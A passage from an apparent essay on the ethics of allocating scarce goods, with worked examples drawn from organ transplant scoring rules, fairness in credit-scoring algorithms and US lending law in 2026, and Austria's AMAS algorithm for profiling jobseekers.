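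Even after the correction, someone whose antibodies rule out half of all donors gets only 0.45 points, a tenth or less of what a type O patient gets for losing the same share of donors. Competition for type O lungs justifies some difference, but probably not one this large. A luck egalitarian would adjust the points until patients with the same medical need had the same chance of a transplant.

### The 2026 change

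The most recent revision began as an attempt to get staff to follow the ranking. In October 2025, the Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA), the federal agency that oversees OPTN, reported that lungs had increasingly gone to patients out of order since 2023. Long distances and many competing hospitals at the top of each list make offers harder to arrange. OPTN's board decided to favour nearby patients more strongly so that staff would have less reason to skip patients.

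The board approved the change as an emergency measure by 30 votes to 2, according to the minutes of that meeting (OPTN, 2025). The lung committee had "unanimously expressed discomfort", because out-of-order offers were already falling towards their earlier level. It backed this version only in case the board insisted on acting, by 9 votes to 0 with 3 abstentions. In the committee's modelling, a weight above 15 per cent was associated with more deaths on the waiting list.

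HRSA's *Changes to the Lung Composite Allocation Score (CAS) Now in Effect* lists a rise in the weight for efficiency from 10 to 15 per cent and a new scale for distance. Over long distances, the new scale makes more difference than the extra weight. Being 1,000 rather than 400 nautical miles from the donor used to lower a patient's score by about 1.3 points. The same difference now lowers it by 9 points, almost twice what she can get for having type O blood.

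Cleveland Clinic's *New Analysis Finds Geographical Differences in Access to Donor Lungs, Transplants* (2026) summarises a study of 3,917 candidates. Even before the allocation rule changed, hospitals in the West had access to about 30 per cent fewer suitable donors than those in the Midwest, after allowing for distance. When the researchers applied the new rule, 23.9 per cent of the candidates who had ranked in the top ten for an organ dropped out of the top ten, and patients with blood type O lost more than others.

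Neeraj Sinha, in a public comment on OPTN's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy*, objects that the change reverses part of the blood-type correction by cutting 5 points to 4.72. He is right that it reduces the correction, but Nora loses only 0.28 points from this cut, while she loses 5.3 points relative to Omar from the new distance scale. Patients who can use few donors need to search a wider area, so points for being nearby work against the points for biological disadvantage, even if nobody intends it.

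The board has a serious argument, since a fair ranking protects nobody if staff ignore it. But the patients who lose places under the new rule did not cause the problem, which was already shrinking when the board voted. The Lung Transplant Foundation (a patients' group) and the main international society of heart and lung transplant specialists both oppose the change. The public could comment until 3 July 2026. The new rule expires in May 2027 unless the board adopts it permanently or replaces it.

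### Giving back lost waiting time

Waiting time matters far more for kidneys, where each year adds a point to a patient's score. An adult who is not yet on dialysis can start to accumulate waiting time once her estimated kidney function falls to 20 millilitres a minute. Laboratories estimate kidney function from creatinine, a waste product in the blood. A widely used equation from 2009 multiplied the estimate by 1.159 for Black patients, because Black participants in the underlying studies had more creatinine, on average, at the same measured kidney function.

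The multiplier made Black patients wait longer to qualify. A Black patient with an estimate of 18 before multiplication had 20.9 on her record, which was too high to qualify. If her kidney function was falling by 2 points a year, she had to wait about 1.4 years longer than a white patient with the same blood test result.

OPTN banned race-based formulas in 2022. From January 2023, it required hospitals to identify the Black candidates on their lists whom these formulas had delayed and restore their lost waiting time.

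The credits do not help the patients who lost the most, such as those who died before their hospital reviewed its waiting list or whose doctors never referred them because the old formula overstated their kidney function. A hospital needs an old blood test to calculate the credit, so patients who rarely saw a doctor are likely to get less. The ban on the old formula took effect only months before the credits, so comparing transplant rates over time cannot easily separate the effects of the two changes.

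Some patients have sued over the formula. In 2023, Anthony Randall, a Black man waiting for a kidney in Los Angeles, sued Cedars-Sinai hospital and UNOS, which then ran the network for the government. He alleged that the formula had unlawfully denied him and others waiting time they should have had. A patient who lost places because of the credits might also sue, since only Black candidates receive them. The Supreme Court's 2023 ruling on university admissions restricts most uses of race but recognises an exception for remedying specific, identified discrimination that broke the law. The credits look like such a remedy if the multiplier was unlawful discrimination, but they are harder to defend under this exception if it was an honest scientific mistake.

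### Repairing a wrong and compensating bad luck

Nora's blood-type points and a restored year on the kidney list both help someone disadvantaged through no fault of her own, but the reasons for granting them differ. Nobody is responsible for Nora's type O blood, whereas the kidney patient lost her place because an institution applied a faulty rule to her.

Whether the hospital is repairing a wrong or compensating for bad luck affects how much each person should get. Repair aims to put a patient where she would have been without the wrong, so the hospital counts her waiting time from the date she would have qualified. Compensation aims at equality between people with different luck, so the right number of points for Nora depends on how everybody else is doing. Repair ends once the hospital has dealt with the old cases, whereas patients with type O will need their points for as long as lungs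 are scarce.

Libertarians can accept repair, though not compensation for bad luck, because repair falls under Nozick's principle of rectification. The kidney case fits that principle imperfectly, since nobody on the list owns a kidney. But donors gave their organs to a system with published rules, under which waiting time began at a certain level of kidney function, and the formula kept some patients from getting the waiting time they were due. Rawls's point about announced rules also supports these patients' claim to repair. What they are owed is unusually easy to calculate for a historical injustice, because it takes one old blood test and a multiplication rather than a record of ownership going back centuries.

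The credits don't create any kidneys, so other patients, who did nothing wrong, have to wait longer. The best answer to them is that part of their lead came from the error, and they were never entitled to it. Those who had planned their lives around an expected transplant date may still have a fair complaint about how the change was made.

A luck egalitarian will think that repair helps too few people. Suppose a white patient also loses 1.4 years, because her town has no kidney specialist and her doctor doesn't know when to refer people. She gets no credit, while a prosperous Black patient with excellent doctors may get 1.4 years. Nozick's theory supports this difference, because only the Black patient was wronged. But if what matters is losing time through no fault of their own, the two have the same claim. An allocator can accept both principles, but it should record which one each adjustment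 serves. Evidence that the formula was harmless would weaken the case for the credit but not for Nora's points.

### Priority for people who agree to donate

Organ allocation systems also reward behaviour. Living donors get 5 points for having actually given an organ. These points also help people in a position like the burning-house rescuer's, since a living donor who later falls ill took that risk for somebody else.

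Israel goes further and rewards people for agreeing to donate. Under a 2008 law, people who signed a donor card at least three years before joining a waiting list get some priority over people who did not. Those whose close relatives signed a card get a smaller advantage, and those who gave an organ themselves, or whose family agreed to donate a dead relative's organs, get the largest. Medical criteria still apply, and a registered donor does not overtake a patient whose need is far more urgent.

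The economists Avraham Stoler, Judd Kessler, Alvin Roth and their colleagues compared donation requests before and after the public learned of the law. Families agreed to donate in 45 per cent of cases from 1998 to 2010 and in 55.1 per cent from 2011 to 2015. The comparison has no control group, so publicity or better-trained hospital staff may explain part of the rise. If the law caused even half of the rise, some people who never signed a donor card are alive because of it. That is a good argument for the law, even for someone who doesn't care whether patients deserve priority.

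A donor card is a weak measure of desert. Very few people die in circumstances that allow donation, so most of those who sign never give anything. They contribute a willingness to give, which requires almost no sacrifice. People can also sign insincerely. Israel's form let them make donation depend on a clergyman's consent after their death, so they could gain priority and rely on him to refuse. When Kessler and Roth built a similar loophole into a laboratory game, most players used it, and it eliminated the increase in donations that priority had produced.

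Other parts of the law reward luck. A patient can get points because her sister signed a card, though she has done nothing herself, and an immigrant who arrived a year ago could not have signed three years ago. A luck egalitarian would drop the points for relatives and count the immigrant's time only from arrival. But those points may persuade families to agree to donate, so removing them might lead to more deaths.

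A libertarian can defend the idea more simply, by arguing that donors may attach conditions to a gift. Members of LifeSharers, an American network founded in 2002, did this without legislation by asking for their organs to go first to other members. The same freedom would also allow a donor to give her organs only to people of her own religion or race, which most organ systems forbid.

### Livers and drinking

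Alcohol-related liver disease is the hardest case for an allocator that considers patients' responsibility for their illness. Many transplant programmes have required patients to go six months without drinking before they can join the waiting list. One argument for the rule is based on likely outcomes, because a patient who stops drinking may recover without surgery, and one who has stopped for six months may be less likely to start again. The other is that patients are responsible for their past drinking.

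Alvin Moss and Mark Siegler defended the second argument in JAMA in 1991. They argued that patients are responsible for seeking treatment for an addiction, though not to blame for having it, and that those who don't seek treatment should have lower priority than people whose livers fail through no fault of their own. Carl Cohen and Martin Benjamin replied in the same journal that hospitals don't examine other patients' conduct in this way, and that singling out drinkers is unfair unless they do.

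Many of the sickest patients would die during a six-month wait. Philippe Mathurin and colleagues tested early transplants on 26 patients in France and Belgium who had severe alcohol-related hepatitis and had not responded to drug treatment. Six months later, 77 per cent were alive, compared with 23 per cent of similar patients who had no transplant. Three of the 26 eventually drank again. The hospitals had chosen patients with strong family support and no earlier episode of liver failure, so these results would not hold for everyone. In a later, larger study led by Alexandre Louvet, 34 per cent of early transplant patients drank again within two years, compared with 25 per cent of those who had stopped drinking for six months before their transplant. More of the early transplant patients also drank heavily.

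This evidence weakens the predictive argument for a fixed wait, but it suggests that a period without alcohol has some predictive value. A hospital could treat that period as one factor among several, as the lung score treats predicted survival. A rule that excludes people who would probably do well needs support from the argument from responsibility.

That argument is hard to defend on luck egalitarian grounds. Twin studies attribute about half of the variation in alcohol use disorder to genes, and upbringing and work account for some of the rest. Roemer's method would compare a patient only with people of the same type, so a man from a family and a trade in which nearly everyone drinks heavily might turn out to have drunk less than most people of his type. Two people who drink the same amount can also suffer very different liver damage. Most heavy drinkers never develop cirrhosis, so a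 drinker who needs a transplant has had worse luck than others who took the same risk. An allocator that wanted to charge people for taking that risk would have to charge all the drinkers, for instance through an alcohol tax that pays for treatment, and could then treat patients without considering who was to blame.

### Anderson's objections

The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson rejects the starting point of arguments like these. In *What Is the Point of Equality?* (Ethics, 1999), she argued that luck egalitarianism abandons people whose troubles are their own fault and insults those whose troubles are not.

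Her example of abandonment is an uninsured driver who causes a crash with a reckless turn. If inequality that results from choices people are responsible for is acceptable, an ambulance crew that learns he was to blame has no duty of justice to save him. The theory also doesn't protect people who knowingly choose dangerous but useful jobs, or who live in earthquake zones. It is particularly hard on those who give up paid work to look after children or sick relatives, because on a strict reading they chose to be poor. Ana would be one of them if she stopped work after four hours to nurse a parent.

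Anderson's second objection is that people who do get help must present themselves as inferior to claim it. She imagines a state board writing to disabled, untalented and unattractive citizens to say it is sending them money because their lives are worth less than other people's or because nobody wants what they can offer. She argues that such help expresses pity, and that no one could accept the letter and still feel equal to those who wrote it. Officials would also have to pry into how people live, and judge it, to decide who qualifies.

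Under her alternative, democratic equality, the test is whether people can live together without domination. Everyone should have what they need to take part in society as an equal, including health care, and should not lose it by behaving foolishly.

Luck egalitarians have several replies to the charge of abandonment. Shlomi Segall, in *Health, Luck, and Justice* (2010), keeps the principle for inequalities but adds a separate duty to meet everyone's basic needs, so hospitals must treat the reckless driver. He also counts an outcome as brute luck if it would be unreasonable to expect the person to avoid it, which covers the carer and the firefighter. On Richard Arneson's view, helping someone matters more the worse her life is and somewhat less the more she is to blame for it, so a dying man can have a strong claim even if he was careless.

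Critics answer that Segall's reply relies on a different principle, the duty to meet needs, to justify saving the driver. That seems correct but not damaging, because hardly anyone thinks a hospital should follow only one principle. The lung score would be much worse if it used only one of its six principles.

Scarcity also weakens the objection. Anderson's ambulance could save the driver with little loss to others. But when two patients need the same liver, one will go without it under any rule. Democratic equality doesn't settle which one, because both need the liver to survive and to live as equals. The hospital needs some further reason for choosing, and if it accepts predicted survival as a reason, it would have to explain why blame can never be one.

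Anderson's charge of disrespect applies more strongly to some adjustments than others. Nora's 5 points need no humiliating letter. A laboratory reports her blood type, and she gets the points because she can use fewer donors, which implies nothing about the worth of her life. Returning years of waiting time to kidney patients is similar, since it acknowledges that an institution was at fault. But a committee that interviews a patient about his drinking, his marriage and his willpower before deciding whether he may live does show the disrespect Anderson describes. It also gives patients an obvious reason to hide the truth from their doctors if telling it could keep them from getting a liver. Israel's rule avoids most of this. It depends only on whether someone signed a card, anybody who learns of the rule in time can meet it, and a patient who did not sign stays on the list.

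## Credit scores and lending to people with poor starting positions

A loan differs from a kidney or a university place because the person who gets it has to pay it back. If she can't, she may end up worse off than if the lender had turned her down. An allocation system meant to help people with poor starting positions therefore has to predict how a loan would affect them, as well as decide who should get one.

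### What a credit score measures

A credit score predicts whether somebody will fall seriously behind on a debt. Researchers often use scores from the US credit bureau TransUnion, which run from 300 to 850, and count a borrower as having defaulted if she falls at least 90 days behind on any account during roughly the next year and a half. FICO, which produces the best-known American scores, publishes approximate weights for five kinds of information, each of which reflects both conduct and circumstances.

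| Input | Weight | Conduct it reflects | Circumstances it reflects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment history | 35% | Paying on time | Having savings or family money to absorb a shock |
| Amounts owed | 30% | Borrowing with restraint | Income, and the limits that earlier lenders set |
| Length of credit history | 15% | Looking after old accounts | Age, and whether a parent helped with a first account |
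| New credit | 10% | Applying for few loans at once | Having to borrow in an emergency |
| Mix of credit | 10% | Managing several kinds of debt | Having had access to a mortgage or car loan |

Suppose Dina and Paul each take home $2,500 a month and save $200 of it. After a year they have $2,400 each, and then each needs a $3,000 car repair. Paul borrows the missing $600 from his parents. Dina has nobody to ask, so she pays the garage and leaves a $600 card bill unpaid. At $200 a month, she needs three months to catch up, which puts her 90 days behind. Paul also has a longer credit history, because his parents added him to their card when he was 18.

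Dina and Paul have been equally prudent, so the gap between their credit scores doesn't reflect a difference in effort. It may still accurately predict who will miss payments, since another breakdown would probably put Dina behind again but not affect Paul's record.

### Three rules for a lender

Suppose a lender earns $100 on each repaid loan and loses $400 on each default. If *p* is the chance of repayment, the lender's expected profit per loan is 100*p* − 400(1 − *p*), which is positive when *p* is above 80 per cent. Suppose also that Paul has a 90 per cent chance of repaying and Dina has a 75 per cent chance.

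A libertarian starts from freedom of contract. The lender owns the money and may lend it on any terms a borrower accepts. A lender that wants profit will lend to Paul and either refuse Dina or charge her more. It would break even on borrowers like her if it earned $133 on each repaid loan. Nozick's theory permits this rule but doesn't require it, since an owner may also lend at a loss out of kindness.

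A desert theorist would reward repayment conduct. If desert follows effort, Dina and Paul should get the same terms, but if it follows on-time repayment of earlier loans, Paul should get better ones. The closest criterion in computer science is equal opportunity, which *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016) defines as giving people who will repay the same chance of a loan regardless of group. This resembles desert, but it depends on a predicted outcome instead of a realised one. It also requires nothing for people who will default, even if they default because their car broke down.

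A luck egalitarian would lower the threshold for people in Dina's position or give them easier terms, such as more time after a missed payment. Roemer's method would compare her only with other borrowers who have no family money. A much cruder version, which computer scientists call demographic parity, requires lenders to approve the same share of applicants from each group.

Adjustments of this kind invite the complaint that a lender has passed over someone better qualified. Binns (2020) argues in *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness* that this complaint depends on unstated assumptions about which people are alike. If Dina's score is lower only because her parents are poor, a luck egalitarian will say that she and Paul are alike in the way that matters. That is a good answer to Paul, but it doesn't answer the lender, who still expects to lose $25 on Dina whatever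 the reason for her lower score.

### When a lower threshold harms the group

Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, asked how lending rules affect borrowers' later scores. In their simulations, a repaid loan raises a borrower's score by 75 points, a default lowers it by 150 and a refusal leaves it unchanged. The expected change from a loan is therefore

75*p* − 150(1 − *p*) = 225*p* − 150

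which is positive only if *p* is above two-thirds. With the lender's break-even point at 80 per cent, applicants between 67 and 80 per cent would gain on average from loans that a profit-maximising lender refuses. Below 67 per cent, a loan is a bad bet for both sides.

In a hypothetical disadvantaged group of 100 applicants, 20 have a 90 per cent chance of repaying, 40 have a 75 per cent chance and 40 have a 40 per cent chance.

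| Who gets a loan | Loans | Expected defaults | Change in the group's average score | Lender's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only those with a 90% chance | 20 | 2 | +10.5 | $1,000 |
| Those with a 75% chance too | 60 | 12 | +18 | $0 |
| Everyone | 100 | 36 | −6 | −$8,000 |

Lending to the middle band costs the lender $1,000 and helps the group on average, but ten people in the band default and lose 150 points each. They would have kept their scores if the lender had refused them. Lending to everyone leaves the group worse off than if nobody had borrowed.

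Requiring equal approval rates can lead a lender to approve so many people in a lower-scoring group that the group's average score falls. If the other group is much larger and safer, most of the profit comes from it, so the lender picks a rate that suits that group and applies it to both. Liu and colleagues tested this on 301,536 American credit scores from 2003, with Black borrowers as 18 per cent of the population and white borrowers as 82 per cent. Equal approval rates lowered Black borrowers' average score when a default cost the lender four times what a repaid loan earned, but not when it cost ten times what a repaid loan earned, because the lender then needed a 91 per cent chance of repayment to break even and was stricter with everyone. Neither profit maximisation nor equal opportunity lowered the average in either case.

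But equal opportunity isn't safe in general. Liu and colleagues prove that it can lead a lender to approve fewer disadvantaged applicants than profit maximisation would. This happens if, under profit maximisation, the disadvantaged group is approved less often overall but a larger share of its reliable borrowers get loans than in the other group. They also show that lowering the threshold is less likely to do harm if the lender has been underestimating the group's ability to repay.

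The figures of 75 and 150 are assumptions, and the model covers only one round of loans. It also leaves out any harm from being refused a loan. Dina might lose her job without a car, or she might borrow from someone who charges far more. Either would strengthen the case for lending to her.

### When the borrowers come back

Later work follows borrowers for longer, and some of it gives more support to lower thresholds. Suppose an applicant has a 78 per cent chance of repaying, and the lender expects to lose $10 on her loan. If she repays, her score rises and her chance of repaying a second loan is 88 per cent, which gives that loan an expected profit of $40. If she defaults, the lender can refuse her a second loan. Since she has a 78 per cent chance of reaching the second loan, the lender can expect about $31 from it, which more than covers the $10 loss.

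Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness*, show when this reasoning holds. They compare lending policies by how each performs on the population it has produced. In simulations based on American credit scores, policies that gave fairness little or no weight were poor choices, because some fairer policy later did at least as well for both the lender and the disadvantaged group, and better for one of them. The comparison leaves out the cost of the first round, but that cost is small when the applicants are just below the break-even point.

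The result depends on what the lender means by fairness. A lender that wants to help the worst-off group approves more people from that group, and nobody else loses a loan. The paper calls this Rawlsian, although Rawls did not intend his principles for decisions by a single bank. A lender that wants to close the gap between groups may also reject people in the advantaged group whom it would otherwise have approved, and the loss from those rejections can cancel the gain.

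A lender's gain is also poor evidence that borrowers are better off. A lender that judges its policy by accuracy counts a correct refusal as a success, so it can gain when new borrowers default, because their lower scores make them easier to classify. Valdrighi and colleagues don't contradict the earlier warning, since borrowers still gain on average when the threshold drops from 80 to 75 per cent, but not when it drops to 40.

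Other simulations run for many rounds. In *Dynamic Modeling and Equilibria in Fair Decision Making* (2019), the disadvantaged group stagnated when lenders followed no fairness rule, while both groups improved under equal opportunity. Equal approval rates also ended well for both, after a period of harm to the advantaged group. *Simulating Eutopia* (2026) points out that a lender can treat groups equally while repeatedly lending to the same wealthy members of each. Its simulated lender reached almost everyone when it aimed for equal outcomes, but stayed selective under equal opportunity. The paper concludes that pursuing equal outcomes over many rounds refutes the claim of delayed harm. That seems too strong, because Liu and colleagues were warning about rules that ignore how loans affect borrowers, and had themselves proposed choosing loans by that effect.

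Real lenders also learn whether an applicant repays only if they approve her. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) finds that algorithms designed to be fair can fail to reduce unfairness across the whole population if they don't account for this. One remedy, which CCC mentions, is to approve some low-scoring applicants at random. The lender would learn a lot from these loans, but some of the borrowers would default.

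### Better information and the way back to approval

If missing information is the problem, a lender can try to collect more. *Tracking and Improving Information in the Service of Fairness* (2019) examines this approach using Liu and colleagues' set-up. The most promising source for people like Dina is cash-flow data, the record of money entering and leaving a bank account. Her account would show twelve months of steady saving, one large repair bill and a prompt recovery. Cash-flow data could also help someone who has paid her rent on time for years but never had a loan.

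The same account would show that Dina has no financial reserve. Cash-flow data can give a fairer picture of her conduct while making her poverty easier to see, and a profit-seeking lender will use both. A luck egalitarian would want the lender to count the evidence of saving and give little weight to the low balance, but a more accurate score will do that only if someone designs it to.

Rejected applicants also differ in how hard it would be for them to get approved. Fang, Chen and Ansell (2026), in *Effort-Centric Fairness in Lending Decisions*, measure this by the smallest set of feasible changes, weighted by difficulty, that would win approval. They call this effort, meaning the work an applicant would still have to do, not the work she has already done. In their mortgage data, rejected women needed larger changes than rejected men despite similar default rates and credit scores, even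 when the model approved both sexes at equal rates. The gap varied considerably between runs of the experiment.

One rejected applicant in the study had an income of $92,000 and a credit score of 662. All five plans the model produced included finding a co-borrower, and one also required about 13 more points and $25,000 more income. Whether someone can find a co-borrower depends largely on having a partner or relative with good credit, so this "effort" depends a lot on luck.

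### The law in late 2026

The US Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids lenders to discriminate by race, colour, religion, national origin, sex, marital status, age or receipt of public assistance. For nearly fifty years, its implementing regulation also recognised disparate impact, or the "effects test", which let applicants challenge a neutral-looking rule that disadvantaged a protected group without a good business reason. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) removed the test in April 2026. CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) argues that the Act's text never authorised the test, although the regulators who adopted it had relied on congressional reports that did support it. The change took effect on 21 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley's summary, *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*.

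Under the new regulation, a neutral rule breaks the law only if the lender designed or applied it as a proxy, intending to advantage or disadvantage people because of a protected characteristic. A lender may therefore heavily weight a long credit history even if this excludes more Black applicants. The Fair Housing Act still applies to mortgage lenders, and the Supreme Court accepted disparate-impact claims under it in 2015. However, federal agencies are unlikely to pursue such claims. Berry (2026), in *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*, reports that the Federal Trade Commission has also stopped doing so.

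The same rule restricts special purpose credit programmes, through which lenders offer loans to groups that have trouble getting them. According to the National Consumer Law Center (NCLC), the Act itself allows such programmes for economically disadvantaged people or to meet special social needs. Under the rule, for-profit lenders may no longer use race, colour, national origin or sex to decide who is eligible. They may use other protected characteristics, such as age, only with evidence that each participant would otherwise not get the loan because of that characteristic.

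The rule also stops for-profit lenders from using a programme to give cheaper loans to people who already qualify for expensive ones. A lender could previously include people who would probably get credit only on worse terms, but it must now show that the group would not get such credit at all.

Dina could still benefit, because the CFPB's example reasons for a programme include lack of credit experience. A luck egalitarian may prefer this criterion to race, since it doesn't favour a rich Black applicant over a poor white one. But the criterion will miss disadvantages that come from race itself. The ban on intentional proxies also prevents a bank from choosing neighbourhoods in order to reach Black borrowers.

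Regulators have also stopped encouraging special purpose credit programmes. The CFPB rescinded its advice on them in June, according to PYMNTS's *CFPB Revokes Lending Guidance for Disadvantaged Borrowers* (2026). On 25 August, seven agencies withdrew a 2022 statement encouraging the programmes, according to NCUA (2026), the federal regulator of credit unions. Under the withdrawal notice from the housing finance regulator FHFA (2026), lenders should not rely on the 2022 statement. The Federal Reserve withdrew it separately, as Cooley's *Federal Agencies Rescind Interagency Statement on Special Purpose Credit Programs* explains. Place (2026) reports in *Banks ended aid to minority borrowers before official ban* that some banks had already closed their programmes.

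Community banks have objected that excluding race and sex makes the programmes less effective at increasing credit in underserved areas (ICBA, *Agencies rescind SPCP statement*, 2026). On 29 October, the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers sued to stop the changes to the regulation. Their case includes evidence that lenders refuse mortgages to applicants of colour more often even when credit scores and incomes are the same (Rouzer, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, 2026). If that gap reflects discrimination, a libertarian could support the programmes as partial rectification. Either way, she should dislike the new restrictions, because they stop a private bank from choosing to lend its own money to people it wants to help.

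The European Union regulates credit scoring systems more than their results. Its AI Act classifies assessing people's creditworthiness as high-risk, which, according to Fang and colleagues, means evaluating fairness before deployment and throughout use. The Act doesn't require equal approval rates or specify which principle of fairness a lender should apply, so a bank could comply and still refuse Dina.

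### Who should pay

In the example of 100 applicants, lending to the middle band costs $1,000. The lender may recover some of this if borrowers repay and return for profitable loans. Rouzer also cites an estimate that financial institutions would gain $2 billion a year in revenue by giving Black customers the same access to products as white customers. That figure is revenue, not profit, but it suggests that some exclusion is bad business. Competition is one reason lenders may pass up such gains. The lender that makes Dina's first loan takes the initial risk, and a rival may then offer her the second.

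If the lender has to absorb the remaining cost, the rule is easy to enforce and gives the lender a reason to find disadvantaged people who will repay. Liu and colleagues suggest a version in which the lender accepts a fixed loss of profit to raise the disadvantaged group's average score as much as possible. With a budget of just over $1,000, it would lend to the middle band but no further. But the lender did not make Dina's parents poor, so asking it to pay is most reasonable when its own past discrimination or faulty scoring has contributed to the problem.

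A lender can also pass the cost on to its other customers. If it has 500 of them, $2 from each would cover the $1,000. But this charges people for borrowing rather than for being lucky, so a nurse with a car loan would pay while a wealthy person with no debts would not. Other applicants can also lose their loans, which is less visible. When Fang and colleagues reduced the gap in required changes between women and men by more than half, the lender's interest income fell, apparently because the model had become stricter with applicants near the threshold. A second method reduced the gap by over 90 per cent and left interest income almost unchanged, but the lender lost more money to defaults.

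The state is the best candidate to pay for brute luck, because it can raise the money from everyone according to their means. It could guarantee a quarter of each loss in the middle band. Ten defaults would then cost the state $1,000 and the lender $3,000, and the earnings from the 30 repaid loans would exactly cover the lender's share. The lender would lose $300 on each default, so it would still have reason to choose borrowers carefully. A libertarian would object to the tax, and taxpayers could reasonably ask whether subsidised debt is the best use of their money. Dina fell behind because she was $600 short when her car broke down. A grant or an interest-free advance at that point would have protected her record without requiring any lender to change its threshold.

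## Choosing which jobseekers to help

A public employment service doesn't need to recover the money it spends, so it can help people who will probably not find work. But it has too few advisers and training places for everyone who might want them. Austria's service, the AMS, planned to ration them with an algorithm that predicted each jobseeker's chance of finding work, and to spend the most on people with middling chances.

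### How the model sorted people

The AMS hired a research firm, Synthesis Forschung, to build the system, known as AMAS. *Statistical Profiling as a Targeting Tool* (Eppel, Huemer and colleagues, 2025) describes how it worked. AMAS put each jobseeker in a small group of people with the same combination of 13 characteristics, including age, sex, education, health, care duties, region and recent work record. It then looked up what share of past jobseekers in that group had found unsubsidised work within seven months, and what share had done so within two years.

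| Group | Predicted chance | Planned support |
|---|---|---|
| High | At least 66% of working three months or more in the next seven | Little, because they should find work anyway |
| Middle | Everyone else | Intensive advice and full access to training and subsidised jobs |
| Low | Under 25% of working six months or more in the next two years | Mainly cheaper counselling from an outside organisation |

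There were a few exceptions. People under 25, for example, could not fall into the low group. According to PPC Land, a trade news site, the low group kept access to 90 to 95 per cent of support measures, but not to expensive specialised training.

In 2018 Synthesis published an illustrative version of the model, in which each characteristic adds to or subtracts from a score. As Allhutter, Cech and colleagues (2020) report in *Algorithmic Profiling of Job Seekers in Austria*, being a woman took 0.14 off the score, and care duties counted only for women. Care duties took off another 0.15, a health impairment 0.67, being aged 30 to 49 0.13 and being 50 or over 0.70. A standard formula turns the score *x* into a probability:

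*p* = 1 ÷ (1 + e<sup>−*x*</sup>)

Suppose these weights apply to both predictions, and a young man looking after a child has a 30 per cent chance of work over two years. A young woman with the same record and duties scores 0.29 less, so her chance is 24 per cent, which puts her in the low group while he is in the middle one. A woman over 50 with the same record and duties and a health impairment scores 1.66 less than a healthy young man with that record. Even if his chance were 60 per cent, hers would be 22 per cent, and she would still be in the low group.

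But a lower score can sometimes bring more help. If the young man had a 70 per cent chance over seven months, he would be in the high group and get little support. The young woman, with a 64 per cent chance, would be in the middle group and have full access to training. In a reconstruction by Eppel and colleagues, the middle group had the highest proportion of women. The low group, about 28 per cent of all jobseekers, included many older, ill or low-skilled people, and almost two-thirds of its members had been out of work for a long time.

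### The defence, the critics and the courts

The AMS thought that training was wasted on people who would soon find work without it, and that people in the low group had too little chance of finding a job to benefit much. It defended the weights by saying they captured the "harsh reality" of the labour market. Its president said care duties counted only for women because, in the data, they made very little difference to men's prospects.

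Critics replied that the system would reinforce the inequality it measured, and that jobseekers would struggle to understand or challenge it. Allhutter and colleagues add that it treats unemployment as a result of personal characteristics and leaves out wider economic causes.

The AMS had a good defence for using age and sex in the prediction. If employers turn away women over 50, a model that ignores age and sex will overstate these women's chances, and a service that wants to help them will miss some of them. Most countries that profile jobseekers do it to identify people at risk of long unemployment and help them early. Under such a rule, the 0.70 deducted for being over 50 would get a person more help. Like the hospital algorithm that predicted cost, AMAS could be accurate and still lead to unfair decisions because of how the AMS planned to use its predictions.

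The AMS also could not say that people in the low group deserved less. Austria's Supreme Administrative Court, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2023), notes that AMAS did not factor in motivation, or problems such as addiction, debt and housing. Its closest measure of effort was a person's work record, which also reflects illness and factory closures.

The legal dispute was about data protection. In August 2020 the data protection authority banned AMAS from the start of 2021 unless the AMS could show a proper legal basis. A federal court overturned the ban that December, but the Supreme Administrative Court (Verwaltungsgerichtshof) set aside that decision three years later. The lower court then had to establish whether advisers made the decisions themselves or largely followed the score.

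On 1 September 2025 the court ruled for the AMS again. PPC Land reports that it did so because advisers had to interview each jobseeker first and could correct the result, and the system could not overwrite their corrections. Eurofound's *Austrian Court (BVwG) rules Public Employment Service (AMS) Algorithm Complies with GDPR* (2025) says that the authority could still try an extraordinary appeal. But in VOL.AT's *Court Sides with AMS on Algorithm*, the head of the AMS, Johannes Kopf, says that the ban forced the AMS to delete everything in 2020, at a loss of about €2.5 million, and that it will not revive the project.

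The court's view of advisers is plausible. In a large field experiment in Swiss employment offices, which Eppel and colleagues cite, caseworkers given access to a statistical support system did not significantly change their decisions. A system that doesn't change decisions would also do little good or harm.

### Need, gain and final result

Suppose an employment service has one training place and three candidates.

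| | Chance of work without training | Chance of work with training | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greta | 10% | 15% | 5 |
| Karim | 35% | 55% | 20 |
| Lena | 75% | 80% | 5 |

Greta has the lowest chance of work, Karim gains most from the training, and Lena has the best chance of a job after it. To get as many people as possible into work, an allocator should choose Karim. Without any training, the expected number of the three who find a job is 1.2. Training Karim raises this to 1.4, while training Greta or Lena raises it to only 1.25.

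Lena is the best choice only if the service judges a course by how many of its graduates have jobs. This is a tempting measure because it is easy to collect, and it rewards the service for training people who hardly need it. (Predicted survival after a lung transplant is also a final result, though the lung score's urgency points partly make up for that.)

The AMS wanted to help people like Karim, but AMAS predicted only each person's chance of work, not how much they would gain from help. The AMS assumed that people with middling chances would gain most. If training would raise Greta's chance from 10 to 40 per cent, her gain would be the largest of the three, but AMAS would still put her in the low group.

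### Testing the assumption about gains

Because the AMS had not yet used AMAS to allocate help, Eppel and colleagues could compare the effects of its programmes on people in each group. They had no access to the AMS's calculations, so they built a close copy of the model and applied it to people unemployed between 2014 and 2017. They then matched each programme participant with up to four similar jobseekers who had not joined a programme that month. The table shows the share of each group in unsubsidised work three years later.

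| Programme | Middle group, without and with | Gain in points | Low group, without and with | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training commissioned by the AMS | 46.0% and 50.5% | 4.5 | 21.5% and 23.8% | 2.3 |
| Subsidies for courses on the open market | 48.3% and 53.9% | 5.7 | 21.1% and 27.6% | 6.5 |
| Temporary jobs in public or non-profit organisations | 38.7% and 43.1% | 4.4 | 18.4% and 24.0% | 5.6 |
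| Wage subsidies to private employers | 47.8% and 66.1% | 18.3 | 25.1% and 49.0% | 23.9 |

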